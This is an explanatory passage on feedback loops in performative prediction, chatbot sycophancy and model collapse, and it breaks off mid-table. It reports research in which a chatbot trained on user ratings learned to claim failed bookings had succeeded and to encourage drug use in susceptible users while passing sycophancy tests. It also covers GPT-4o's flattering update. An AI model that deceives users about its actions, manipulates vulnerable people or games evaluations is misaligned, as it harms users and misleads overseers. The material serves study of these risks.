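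## When retraining never settles, or settles on the worst model

The convergence proof for retraining assumes that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Institutions often break this assumption by acting on a cutoff. If a school helps every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set threshold, a tiny change in a prediction can decide whether a student gets help. Such a loop may have no stable model for retraining to settle on.

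### A loop with no stable model

*Performative Prediction* gives a simple example in which retraining never settles. The model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (z − θ)², and the outcome z is 0 if θ exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The best fit to the data is therefore 0 after any prediction above 1/2 and 1 after any other, so no prediction is the best fit to the data it produces. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, with the largest possible loss in every round.

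Grunberg and Modigliani's argument that some forecast always comes true fails here, because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 and never equals the prediction. The sensitivity ε also has no finite value. Predictions of 0.500 and 0.501 produce outcomes that differ by 1, so ε must be at least 1,000, and closer pairs require larger values.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, by Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo, cites public schools in Wisconsin as a real case of such a jump. From 2012 to 2023, a state system estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and used a cutoff of 0.785 to label some students high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) compared 1,888 students on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk. They estimated that a high-risk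 label raised a student's chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The version published in 2025 still cannot rule out that the system had no effect. A null effect would not be surprising, because schools had no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). The jump is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than Farina and Perdomo's wording suggests.

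Suppose a school helps every student with a predicted chance below 78.5%, and help adds 5 points. Even a real jump of that size would disrupt retraining for only some students.

| Chance without help | Chance with help | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | Settles at 65%, with help |
| 76% | 81% | Alternates between 76% and 81% |
| 90% | 95% | Settles at 90%, without help |

Predictions alternate only for students whose chance without help is between 73.5% and 78.5%. Any such cycle in Wisconsin would also have been slow. The eighth-grade model for 2020–21, for example, was trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade five to nine years earlier.

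### Stable models that are hard to find

If the data respond continuously to the model and the parameters are bounded, a stable model exists, however strong the response. The contraction theorem guarantees that retraining will find it if the loop's gain ρ is below 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when ρ is just above 1.

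PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Such a problem is like a huge network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out. A driver who starts at a junction with no street leading in must reach one with no street leading out, because the route can never revisit a junction. But the route may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a general shortcut. A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own.

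The proof disguises other hard problems as retraining problems. Let x be the model's list of parameters, and let the loss be half the squared distance between x and the outcome z. If the population responds with z = g(x), retraining replaces x with g(x). Now take a map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and choose the response

g(x) = (1 − λ)·x + λ·T(x), with λ small.

Every fixed point of g is also a fixed point of T, so any stable model solves the original problem. If T stretches distances by a factor of at most L, then g stretches them by at most 1 + λL, so a small enough λ brings ρ as close to 1 as we like. However, g moves each point only λ times as far as T does, so an error of ε in the stable model becomes a larger error of ε/λ in the original problem.

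A sharper version of the argument needs only a quadratic loss and a linear response, with every parameter between 0 and 1. If the parameters were unbounded, finding a stable model would only require solving a set of linear equations, which is easy. The bounds add the task of working out which parameters end up at 0 or 1, and this can make the problem PPAD-complete.

| Loop gain ρ | Finding a model that is stable to within ε |
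|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining works, but the number of rounds grows like 1/(1 − ρ) |
| Up to 1 plus a small multiple of ε⁴ | Time grows polynomially with the number of parameters and of digits of accuracy |
| Up to 1 plus a small multiple of ε | Time grows polynomially with 1/ε |
| Up to 1 + 68ε | PPAD-complete |

Retraining is already slow when ρ is just below 1. Halving the distance to the stable model takes 69 rounds at ρ = 0.99 and 693 at ρ = 0.999. The algorithm in the second row comes from Anagnostides and colleagues, and the one in the third comes from a 2025 paper by Diakonikolas. Together, these results show that the problem changes from tractable to hard within a narrow range of ρ above 1.

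Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that does not depend on conjectures about PPAD. If a bank can learn about its applicants only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining turns it into, then with ρ slightly above 1, any method may need a number of these steps that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

These are worst-case results. The fixed point of the missed-payments loop, for instance, was easy to calculate even with a gain of 1.1. At moderate accuracy, the hard cases need many parameters that interact in awkward ways, and the theorems do not show that real applicants respond like that. They still imply that once the response is strong, no general method is guaranteed to find a stable model quickly, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly.

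### Randomizing between models

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the institution pick a model at random for each prediction. A mixture of models is stable to within ε if no single model would have had an average loss more than ε below the mixture's on the pooled data that the mixture produces.

They build such mixtures from no-regret learning. Suppose a learner deploys models θ₁ to θ_T, one per round, and sees a data point z_t after each. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A learner is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero on any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent who sees each model before picking the next data point. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each data point to reduce the loss on it, has this property if the loss is convex.

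A population of applicants can do nothing that such an opponent could not, so the guarantee also holds when z_t comes from D(θ_t). For every alternative model θ′,

average of ℓ(z_t; θ_t) ≤ average of ℓ(z_t; θ′) + regret/T.

Each z_t is a fresh draw from D(θ_t), so the difference between the observed losses and their expected values averages out to zero. Averaging over the rounds is the same as picking one of the T models at random. The equal mixture of all T models is therefore stable, in expectation, to within regret/T. This holds for any D, including those with cutoffs and responses of any strength.

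In the cutoff example, an equal mixture of 0.50 and 0.51 is stable to within about 0.005. A prediction of 0.50 leads to an outcome of 1 and a loss of 0.25, while a prediction of 0.51 leads to an outcome of 0 and a loss of 0.2601, so the average loss is 0.25505. The pooled data are half zeros and half ones, so the best single prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. Moving the second prediction closer to 0.50 shrinks the gap between these losses, but no mixture eliminates it.

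Neither prediction is stable alone, because another prediction would have zero loss on the data it produces, and their errors cancel only when their data are pooled. An equal mixture of 0 and 1, the models that ordinary retraining produces, misses stability by 0.75. Retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest round, works much better. Starting from 0, it produces the predictions 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. The mixture of the first 100 is stable to within about 0.025, and that of the first 1,000 to within about 0.003.

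Putting a new model into service can be expensive, so the number of deployments matters. With gradient descent and a convex loss, the proven bound on the error after T deployments shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number needed to reach error ε to roughly d·log(1/ε) for a model with d parameters. Each deployment shows the direction in which the loss falls, so the method can rule out some of the remaining candidate models. A final calculation, with no further deployments, chooses how often to use each model in a random mixture. At high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case. If the response is weak enough that ρ ≤ 1, the average of the models in the mixture is also stable, so the institution does not have to randomize.

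The guarantee still requires a convex loss. Suppose the outcome z always equals the prediction θ, and the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as the prediction gets further from the outcome. Every model then has a loss of 1 on its own data. For any mixture of models, at least one of the constant predictions 0 and 1 would have had a loss of at most 3/4 on the mixture's data. Farina and Perdomo use a loss of this shape to show that without convexity, even approximately stable mixtures may not exist. This matters for AI agents because the loss of a large neural network is not convex in its weights.

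### Retraining towards the highest loss

A stable mixture can also leave students worse off than an unstable prediction would. For the students whose chance of graduating is 76% without help and 81% with it, an equal mixture of predictions of 78.4% and 78.6% is almost perfectly stable. Half of them get help, and 78.5% graduate, which matches the model's average prediction. If the school predicted 78.4% for all of them, everyone would get help and 81% would graduate. The mean squared error would also fall, from 0.169 to 0.155. But the prediction would be 2.6 points too low, so retraining would raise it to 81% and end the help.

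*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a more extreme example, in which retraining converges to the model with the highest loss. The loss is θ²/2 − zθ. To illustrate, suppose θ is the amount of local news a newspaper prints, on a scale from 0 to 1. Printing it costs θ²/2 and earns zθ, where z is readers' interest. Interest depends on coverage, with z = 0.7θ, but the newspaper treats the latest value of z as fixed and chooses the best coverage for it, θ = z. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies coverage by 0.7, shrinking it toward zero.

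| Round | Coverage θ | Actual loss | Loss that retraining expects from the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.200 | −0.245 |
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.098 | −0.120 |
| 2 | 0.49 | −0.048 | −0.059 |
| 3 | 0.343 | −0.024 | −0.029 |

Judged on the current data, each cut to local news looks like an improvement, but readers then lose interest and profit falls. Once readers have responded, the true loss is θ²/2 − 0.7θ² = −0.2θ². A negative loss is a profit, so the worst model is θ = 0, where the loss is highest and the profit is zero. Because ρ = 0.7, the contraction theorem applies and guarantees that retraining converges to this model, which has no local news.

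If we replace 0.7 with a general sensitivity ε, the true loss is (0.5 − ε)·θ². When ε is below 0.5, the stable model is also the best one. When ε is between 0.5 and 1, retraining converges to the worst model. When ε is above 1, retraining moves away from zero, and any newspaper that starts with some local news ends up at full coverage, which is the best available model. In this example, a designer who weakened the feedback from 1.1 to 0.7 to stabilize the loop at zero would make the result worse.

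The general bound on the distance between stable and optimal models, 2Lε/γ, does not help here because it equals 1.4 and no two models are more than 1 apart.

Calibration, meaning that events happen about as often as predicted, does not prevent this problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) considers an event whose probability is 0.01 higher than the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 lower otherwise. Choosing at random, with equal probability, between 0.5 and a number slightly above it gives calibrated forecasts, but their mean squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible here. Always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 gives an error of only 0.01, because it makes the event's probability 0.01 or 0.99, respectively.

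### An agent that can choose its influence

The two best forecasts in Perdomo's example are equally accurate but have opposite effects. If the event is graduating from school, one forecast leads to almost everyone graduating and the other to almost no one graduating. A loss that measures only accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

This becomes more serious when an agent can also decide how strongly it shapes its data. If the newspaper could make its readers depend more on its coverage, raising ε from 0.7 to 0.9, its lowest achievable loss would fall from −0.2 to −0.4. An agent that aimed for performative optimality would therefore have an incentive to increase its influence. An agent that only retrained would treat the data as given, so it would neither pursue this gain nor correct for any harm its influence caused.

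Farina and Perdomo's guarantee holds in either case, because it evaluates every model on the data that the agent's own models produced. Suppose an assistant predicts that a user wants short answers and gives only short ones until the user stops asking for more. Its predictions then look perfect in hindsight, but so would those of an assistant that had done the same with long answers. No-regret learning therefore shows that the loop settles in a weak sense, but not whether the agent's influence was good.

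One remedy is to include the desired effect on the data in the loss, as a lender could by adding a penalty for a high default rate. Miller and colleagues point out that this changes the optimal model but not which models are stable. On data that have already arrived, the penalty is the same for every candidate model, so it cannot affect which one fits best. If the newspaper adds a penalty of (z − 1)² to encourage interest in local news, the total loss is −0.11 at full coverage and 1 at none, but retraining still cuts coverage by 30% a round. The penalty works only if the method for choosing the model also accounts for how people will respond.

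### Methods that aim for the optimal model

Anticipating the response requires knowing something about it. Miller and colleagues first ask when the true loss, measured after people have responded, is convex, because a search that keeps moving downhill on a convex loss cannot get stuck at a poor model. They prove that the true loss is convex when ε ≤ γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, provided that the data satisfy a condition called mixture dominance. This condition requires that, for any fixed model, the loss on data produced by the average of two other models be no higher than the average of its losses on the data that those two produce separately. For some simple responses, the true loss is convex however strong the response, as when a forecast of an election margin shifts the margin in proportion to the forecasting model's parameters.

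A derivative-free method needs no formula for how the data respond to the model. It deploys slightly altered versions of the current model, observes their losses, and moves in the direction that seems to reduce the loss. For a model with d parameters, getting within Δ of the lowest loss takes roughly d²/Δ² samples. A two-stage method needs only about d/Δ, but it assumes that the model shifts each data point by a fixed linear rule, z = z₀ + Mθ. It first deploys random models to estimate M, then deploys a model with every parameter set to zero to collect data that no model has influenced. It can then simulate the response to any model and choose the best one without further deployments. For 11 parameters and Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the derivative-free method takes about 1.2 million samples and the two-stage method takes about 1,100.

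On the credit simulator from *Performative Prediction*, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, but the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. Both reached higher accuracy than retraining methods when the response was weak. With ε = 100, far outside the range covered by the theory, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, while the derivative-free method failed despite extensive tuning. However, the test favoured the two-stage method because the simulated applicants follow exactly the linear rule it assumes.

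| Method | Aims for | What it has to know or assume |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A stable model | Strongly convex loss and a weak response |
| No-regret learning | A stable mixture | Convex loss, and nothing about the response |
| Derivative-free search | The optimal model | That the true loss is convex |
| Two-stage method | The optimal model | The form of the response, but not its size |
| Kim and Perdomo's method (2023) | The optimal model | That predictions affect outcomes but not people's features |

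The last assumption can hold in a hospital, where a prediction of heart disease may change a patient's treatment but not their age or past smoking. It fails for a lender whose applicants close credit lines to improve their scores. Farina and Perdomo note that every known method for finding optimal models makes significant simplifying assumptions about the response.

Some restriction of this kind is probably unavoidable. In strategic classification, where people alter their features to get a favourable decision, finding the best classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues show that it is hard even to find a classifier that no change to a single person's label would improve. Making such improvements one at a time always leads to a classifier of this kind, but it may take exponentially many steps. They also prove that finding one by any method is as hard as a large class of local search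 problems with no known efficient solution.

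## Chatbots that change their users

A lender can check its model against whether borrowers repay, a fact the model doesn't define. Chatbot developers often rely on users' approval instead, and a chatbot can change what its users approve of. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that had become too flattering and agreeable.

### The GPT-4o update

The version was an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring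 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI trains such models by scoring their responses with several reward signals, and the relative weights of those signals affect how the trained model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's use of memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback without fully considering how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Neither account gives the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

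The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but no required test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions. OpenAI's A/B tests measure ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they could not independently check a model trained partly to earn good ratings.

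OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This last change should help with flattery that users come to regret, but it gives a chatbot more time to change what satisfies them.

### The loop in one line

Let x be a user's leaning on some question, with zero as neutral. The chatbot replies with the view g·x, and the user moves a fraction a of the way towards it:

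x(next) = x + a·(g·x − x) = (1 + a·(g − 1))·x.

| a | g | Factor per turn | A leaning of 1 after ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.2 |

The leaning grows if g is above 1 and fades if g is between 0 and 1. The user's susceptibility, a, affects only how fast it grows or fades.

Most people also hear other views. If friends and newspapers pull the user a fraction b of the way back to neutral each turn, the factor becomes 1 + a·(g − 1) − b. In the third row, any b above 0.1 (and below 1) makes the leaning fade. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that earlier models of belief spirals omit this outside influence. It also describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as it satisfies the user, so g changes during the conversation and may not stay at a safe value even if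 it starts at one.

Real opinions also level off. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, measure a user's view as H, the logarithm of the odds that the user gives to a claim. For a user with no initial bias,

dH/dt = G·H − 2r·sinh H.

G is the product of the chatbot's tendency to echo the user and the user's taste for flattery, and r measures how readily the user changes their mind unaided. The neutral view is stable while G is below 2r. Above that threshold it becomes unstable, and an entrenched view appears on each side of it. With r = 0.5 and G = 1.5, a user with even the slightest leaning ends up about 84% sure of it. The loop settles, but which view it settles on depends on the user's first leaning. These parameter values are illustrative, not estimates from real conversations.

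### Careful users are also at risk

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Each user starts undecided and voices an opinion in every round. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one. With probability π it reports, or invents, whatever best supports the user's opinion, and otherwise it reports one of the two at random. A user who trusts the chatbot multiplies the odds of a claim by 1.5 for each piece of evidence supporting it, so twelve more pieces for a false claim than against it make the user 99% sure it is true.

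They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. The share of users who became 99% sure of the false claim rose from almost zero at π = 0 to half at π = 1. Restricting the chatbot to true statements lowered this share, but it stayed higher than with an impartial chatbot because the restricted chatbot could still choose which truths to report. Warning users also helped, especially against extreme flattery, which is easy to detect. But when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, warned users were still at greater risk than users of an impartial chatbot.

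A company that tracks only its users' average opinion can miss these spirals. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a chatbot that generates examples to fit each user's current hypothesis. They prove that the average belief across many users stays the same, while individual users grow more certain of whichever hypothesis they started with.

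In the experiment, 557 people had to find the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers are even. A chatbot gave them further examples over three rounds.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Examples that contradict the user's guess | 14.1% |
| Told to be flattering, free to choose examples | 11.8% |
| Examples that confirm the user's guess | 8.4% |
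| GPT-5.1 with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The predicted difference between contradicting and confirming examples was not statistically significant. The clearest result is the advantage of evidence that doesn't depend on what the user already thinks.

### Training a chatbot on approval

OpenAI stopped the GPT-4o episode within days, so it doesn't show how far training on ratings can go. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran such training until the ratings stopped improving. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on conversations about therapy, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. The same model simulated the users' ratings, except in the conversations about risky decisions, where GPT-4o-mini simulated them.

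The model started out almost entirely well behaved, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed, but users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it. So the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible, so that only those users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging things like drug use. Even when these were 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them, while still giving everyone else suitable advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. In the one-line loop, this corresponds to g differing between users. If g is 0.9 for 98% of users and 1.2 for the rest, the average is 0.906,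 which suggests stability even though the loop is unstable for 2% of users.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The experiments included no real people, so their relevance depends on whether some real users would rate a chatbot this way. That seems likely, since the effect needs only a small minority of users to do so.

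### What happens to real users

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a bias from people to an AI system and back. Fifty people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. New participants who saw the classifier's answers chose "sad" 49.9% of the time before the interaction and 56.3% during it, reaching 61.4% in the final block. No such shift occurred when other people's answers replaced the classifier's.

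One pass through this loop therefore roughly doubled the original bias of three percentage points. The experiment didn't retrain the classifier on the second group's answers, so it doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing. The amplification also depended on noisy data. A classifier trained on accurate labels with a 3% bias reproduced that bias without increasing it. In a separate task, an accurate algorithm improved people's own judgements by as much as a biased one distorted them, but participants thought the biased one had influenced them less than the accurate one had.

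Studies find that people like flattery and are affected by it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those with a flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those with a non-flattering one, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more, which would raise *a* in the one-line loop.

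The effects over several weeks are smaller and less consistent. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. The chatbot groups had twelve conversations about personal problems over three weeks. On a seven-point scale, the flattering group's preference for advice from close friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). Flattery may therefore weaken b, the pull of other people, by making their company less satisfying. But the flattering group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and the study found no significant effect on intellectual humility or emotional well-being. In a separate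 test with 500 people, 54.6% chose the flattering chatbot over the other two.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues. The type of chatbot use that participants were assigned had no significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they may have used it more because they were lonely.

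The most severe cases are the hardest to study, because an experiment that tried to cause delusions would be unethical. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of whom had reported harm from chatbots or showed delusional thinking. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them was weaker and lasted longer. This method shows that one party's messages help to predict the other's, but it can't prove that one party's messages cause the other's.

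### When the standard moves

All these loops have a further problem if the user's approval is also the measure of success. Let s be what the user wants and y what the chatbot provides, and suppose approval is highest when the two match. A natural candidate for a Lyapunov function is V = (s − y)², which falls to zero as the user becomes satisfied. V decreases whether the chatbot moves y towards s or s towards y, so a proof that it decreases shows that the loop settles but not which of the two moved. We can at least judge an assistant that advises a driver by whether the car stays on the road, but there is often no such external test for advice about how to live.

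*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem by letting the reward depend on the user's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who does. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. The total over three steps is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of these scores will convert him.

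The obvious remedy is to choose a better standard, but Carroll and colleagues compare eight and find a serious objection to each. These are six of them:

| Whose preferences count | Why | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at the start | The AI can't gain by changing a standard that is already fixed | It preserves early mistakes and can leave the user unhappy |
| The user's at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | It can pay to change people so that they are easier to please |
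| The user's at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any change counts as a success if the user ends up endorsing it |
| Those the user would have had without the AI | People change anyway | It gives no credit for helping users to develop better preferences |
| Those the user would hold on reflection | They correct for errors and biases | Someone has to decide what they are |
| All those the user could come to hold | Each must rate the AI as no worse than its absence | Often only an AI that does nothing qualifies |

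Judging an assistant by its user's initial preferences stops it from gaining by changing that standard, but it can still change the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences will encourage him to become one. He then hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have wanted it to.

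### A bound on how far users shift

None of these standards can certify that a chatbot's influence is good, but a more modest guarantee could set a limit on how far a chatbot moves its users, over a stated period, from where they would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues similarly define influence as a difference from how the user's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing.

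In the one-line loop without outside influence, suppose that g stays within δ of 1, that x stays between −M and M, and that the chatbot adds a push of its own of at most d to each reply. Each turn then moves the user by at most

a·(δ·M + d).

With a = 0.1, δ = 0.1, M = 10 and d = 0.1, this is 0.11 per turn, or 2.2 over twenty turns.

A stable loop can violate such a bound. With a = 0.5 and g = 0.8, a leaning of 10 falls to 3.5 in ten turns, so the chatbot has moved the user 6.5 points towards what it treats as neutral. Users keep their original leaning only if g = 1, but then nothing corrects the chatbot's small pushes, which can add up for as long as the conversation lasts.

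Researchers can't observe a, g and d directly in a real chatbot, so they have to estimate the shift in a trial. Ibrahim and colleagues' study is a useful template because it includes a group with no chatbot, which shows how much people change anyway. Researchers would also need to measure opinions before and after use, with questions whose answers don't depend on whether users like the chatbot. The estimated shift would play the same role as the sensitivity ε for a lender, but it would apply only to the chatbot, users and period in the trial. A model update like OpenAI's would require a new trial.

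Testing this takes more participants when only a small group of users is susceptible. If 2% of users shift by 5 points on a seven-point scale and the rest don't shift at all, the average changes by only 0.1. With a standard deviation of about one point, as for social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, a trial would need roughly 1,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that change. The groups in their study averaged about 340. Even a large enough trial would show only that the average had moved, so researchers would also have to look for large individual shifts within each group.

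The no-chatbot baseline will become harder to measure as chatbots spread, because people who don't use one still talk to people who do. Someone also has to decide which shifts to limit. A tutor has to change its pupils' beliefs to be useful, and Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm helped people by changing their judgements. A limit is easier to justify for political opinions, or for how much users depend on the chatbot.

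## Models trained on their own output

Developers train generative models, which produce text or images, largely on material from the web. People publish the output there, and some of it enters the next model's training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) points out that LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images used for training, already contains generated ones. The overall share of generated content is hard to measure because detecting it reliably is still an open problem, according to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026).

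At least in the simplest case, a model trained on its own output changes the data in a known way, by adding samples of that output, whereas a lender has to guess how its model will change its applicants.

### A normal distribution refitted to its own samples

A normal distribution has only a mean and a variance to learn. Fit one to real data, draw n samples from it, fit a new normal distribution to those samples, and repeat. A sample's points lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the variance measured around that average comes out slightly too small. If the fit divides by n, each generation multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n. For n = 100, with the original variance set to 1:

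| Generations | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected variance | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| Expected squared error of the mean | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.993 |

The two rows add up to 1 because the lost spread reappears as error in the mean. The model ends up as a narrow distribution centered on the wrong value.

Dividing by n − 1 keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance still shrinks to zero in almost every run because random gains and losses multiply. For example, a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original variance. With n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant.

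With unlimited samples, each generation would copy the last one exactly. Every model would then be an equilibrium, as every temperature was for the reactor with k = 0.1, so nothing would correct an error once it occurred. With finite samples, each generation adds a new sampling error, and these errors accumulate.

If ten of the 100 samples in each generation are instead fresh real data, any error in the mean shrinks by a tenth before the next round of sampling adds new error. The expected variance then settles at about 95% of its true value.

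### The origin of the claim

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known account of this problem, called model collapse. A model first loses the rare cases in its data, and later its output bears little resemblance to the original data. For example, a phrase that appears in one in 1,000 items has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If the next model learns only from that sample, the phrase can never return.

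One test of training models on their own output used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a text collection called wikitext2. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34, which means it predicted each token about as well as someone guessing among 34 equally likely ones. The model then wrote a continuation for every 64-token block of the text, the next model trained on those continuations, and so on for nine generations. In five runs without original training data, the models' performance worsened by 20 to 28 perplexity points. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance worsened only slightly.

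By the ninth generation, one prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Penalizing repetition did not help and doubled the perplexity. Even the degraded models, however, predicted the real text far better than OPT-125m had before any fine-tuning. The experiment shows that performance declines, but total collapse is a theoretical result that assumes endless generations and no original data.

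### A condition for stability

In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), Bertrand, Bose and colleagues keep the original data and add λ generated samples for every real one. Let θ* be the model that best fits the real data. It also fits its own samples best, so with unlimited samples it is a fixed point for any λ. They prove that retraining returns to θ* from any starting point close enough to it, provided that

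λ·(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the output of θ*, so it is small if the model family is good. α measures how sharply the fit to real data worsens as the parameters move away from θ*, and L limits how much that sharpness varies between data points.

The condition comes from comparing the pull of real data, which moves the next model towards θ*, with the pull of generated data, which moves it towards the current model, errors included. The generated data's pull is at most c = λ(1 + Lε/α) times the real data's. The proof shows that retraining multiplies a small error by at most c/(1 − c), which is below 1 when c is below 1/2.

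Even for a perfect model family (ε = 0), this condition allows at most one-third generated data. That limit comes more from the proof than from the loop, because the true factor when ε = 0 is λ/(1 + λ), the generated share itself, which is below 1 as long as any real data remain. Ferbach and colleagues tightened the argument so that it requires only λ < α/(2Lε), with Lε < α. If Lε/α is 0.1, this raises the permitted share of generated data from 31% to 83%.

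The theorem doesn't specify how close the first model has to be to θ*. It also requires α to be positive, but α is usually zero for a large neural network because some parameters can change together without affecting the output. With finite samples, the theorem guarantees only that the model stays near θ*, at a distance that depends on the error added in each round.

In Bertrand and colleagues' experiments, a diffusion model (a type of image generator) trained on small pictures stayed stable with up to one generated image per real one. A similar model trained on faces was stable only with fewer than about one generated image for every two real ones. Every model that trained only on its own output got steadily worse.

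### Replacing old data or adding to them

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They analysed a linear model whose first version learns from real data. In each later round, the current model labels a new batch of the same size, with fresh noise added to the labels.

If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so after n rounds the error is n times that of the first model. If the batches accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore has a weight of 1/i, and adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

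1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger generated sets | Accumulate | All batches real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
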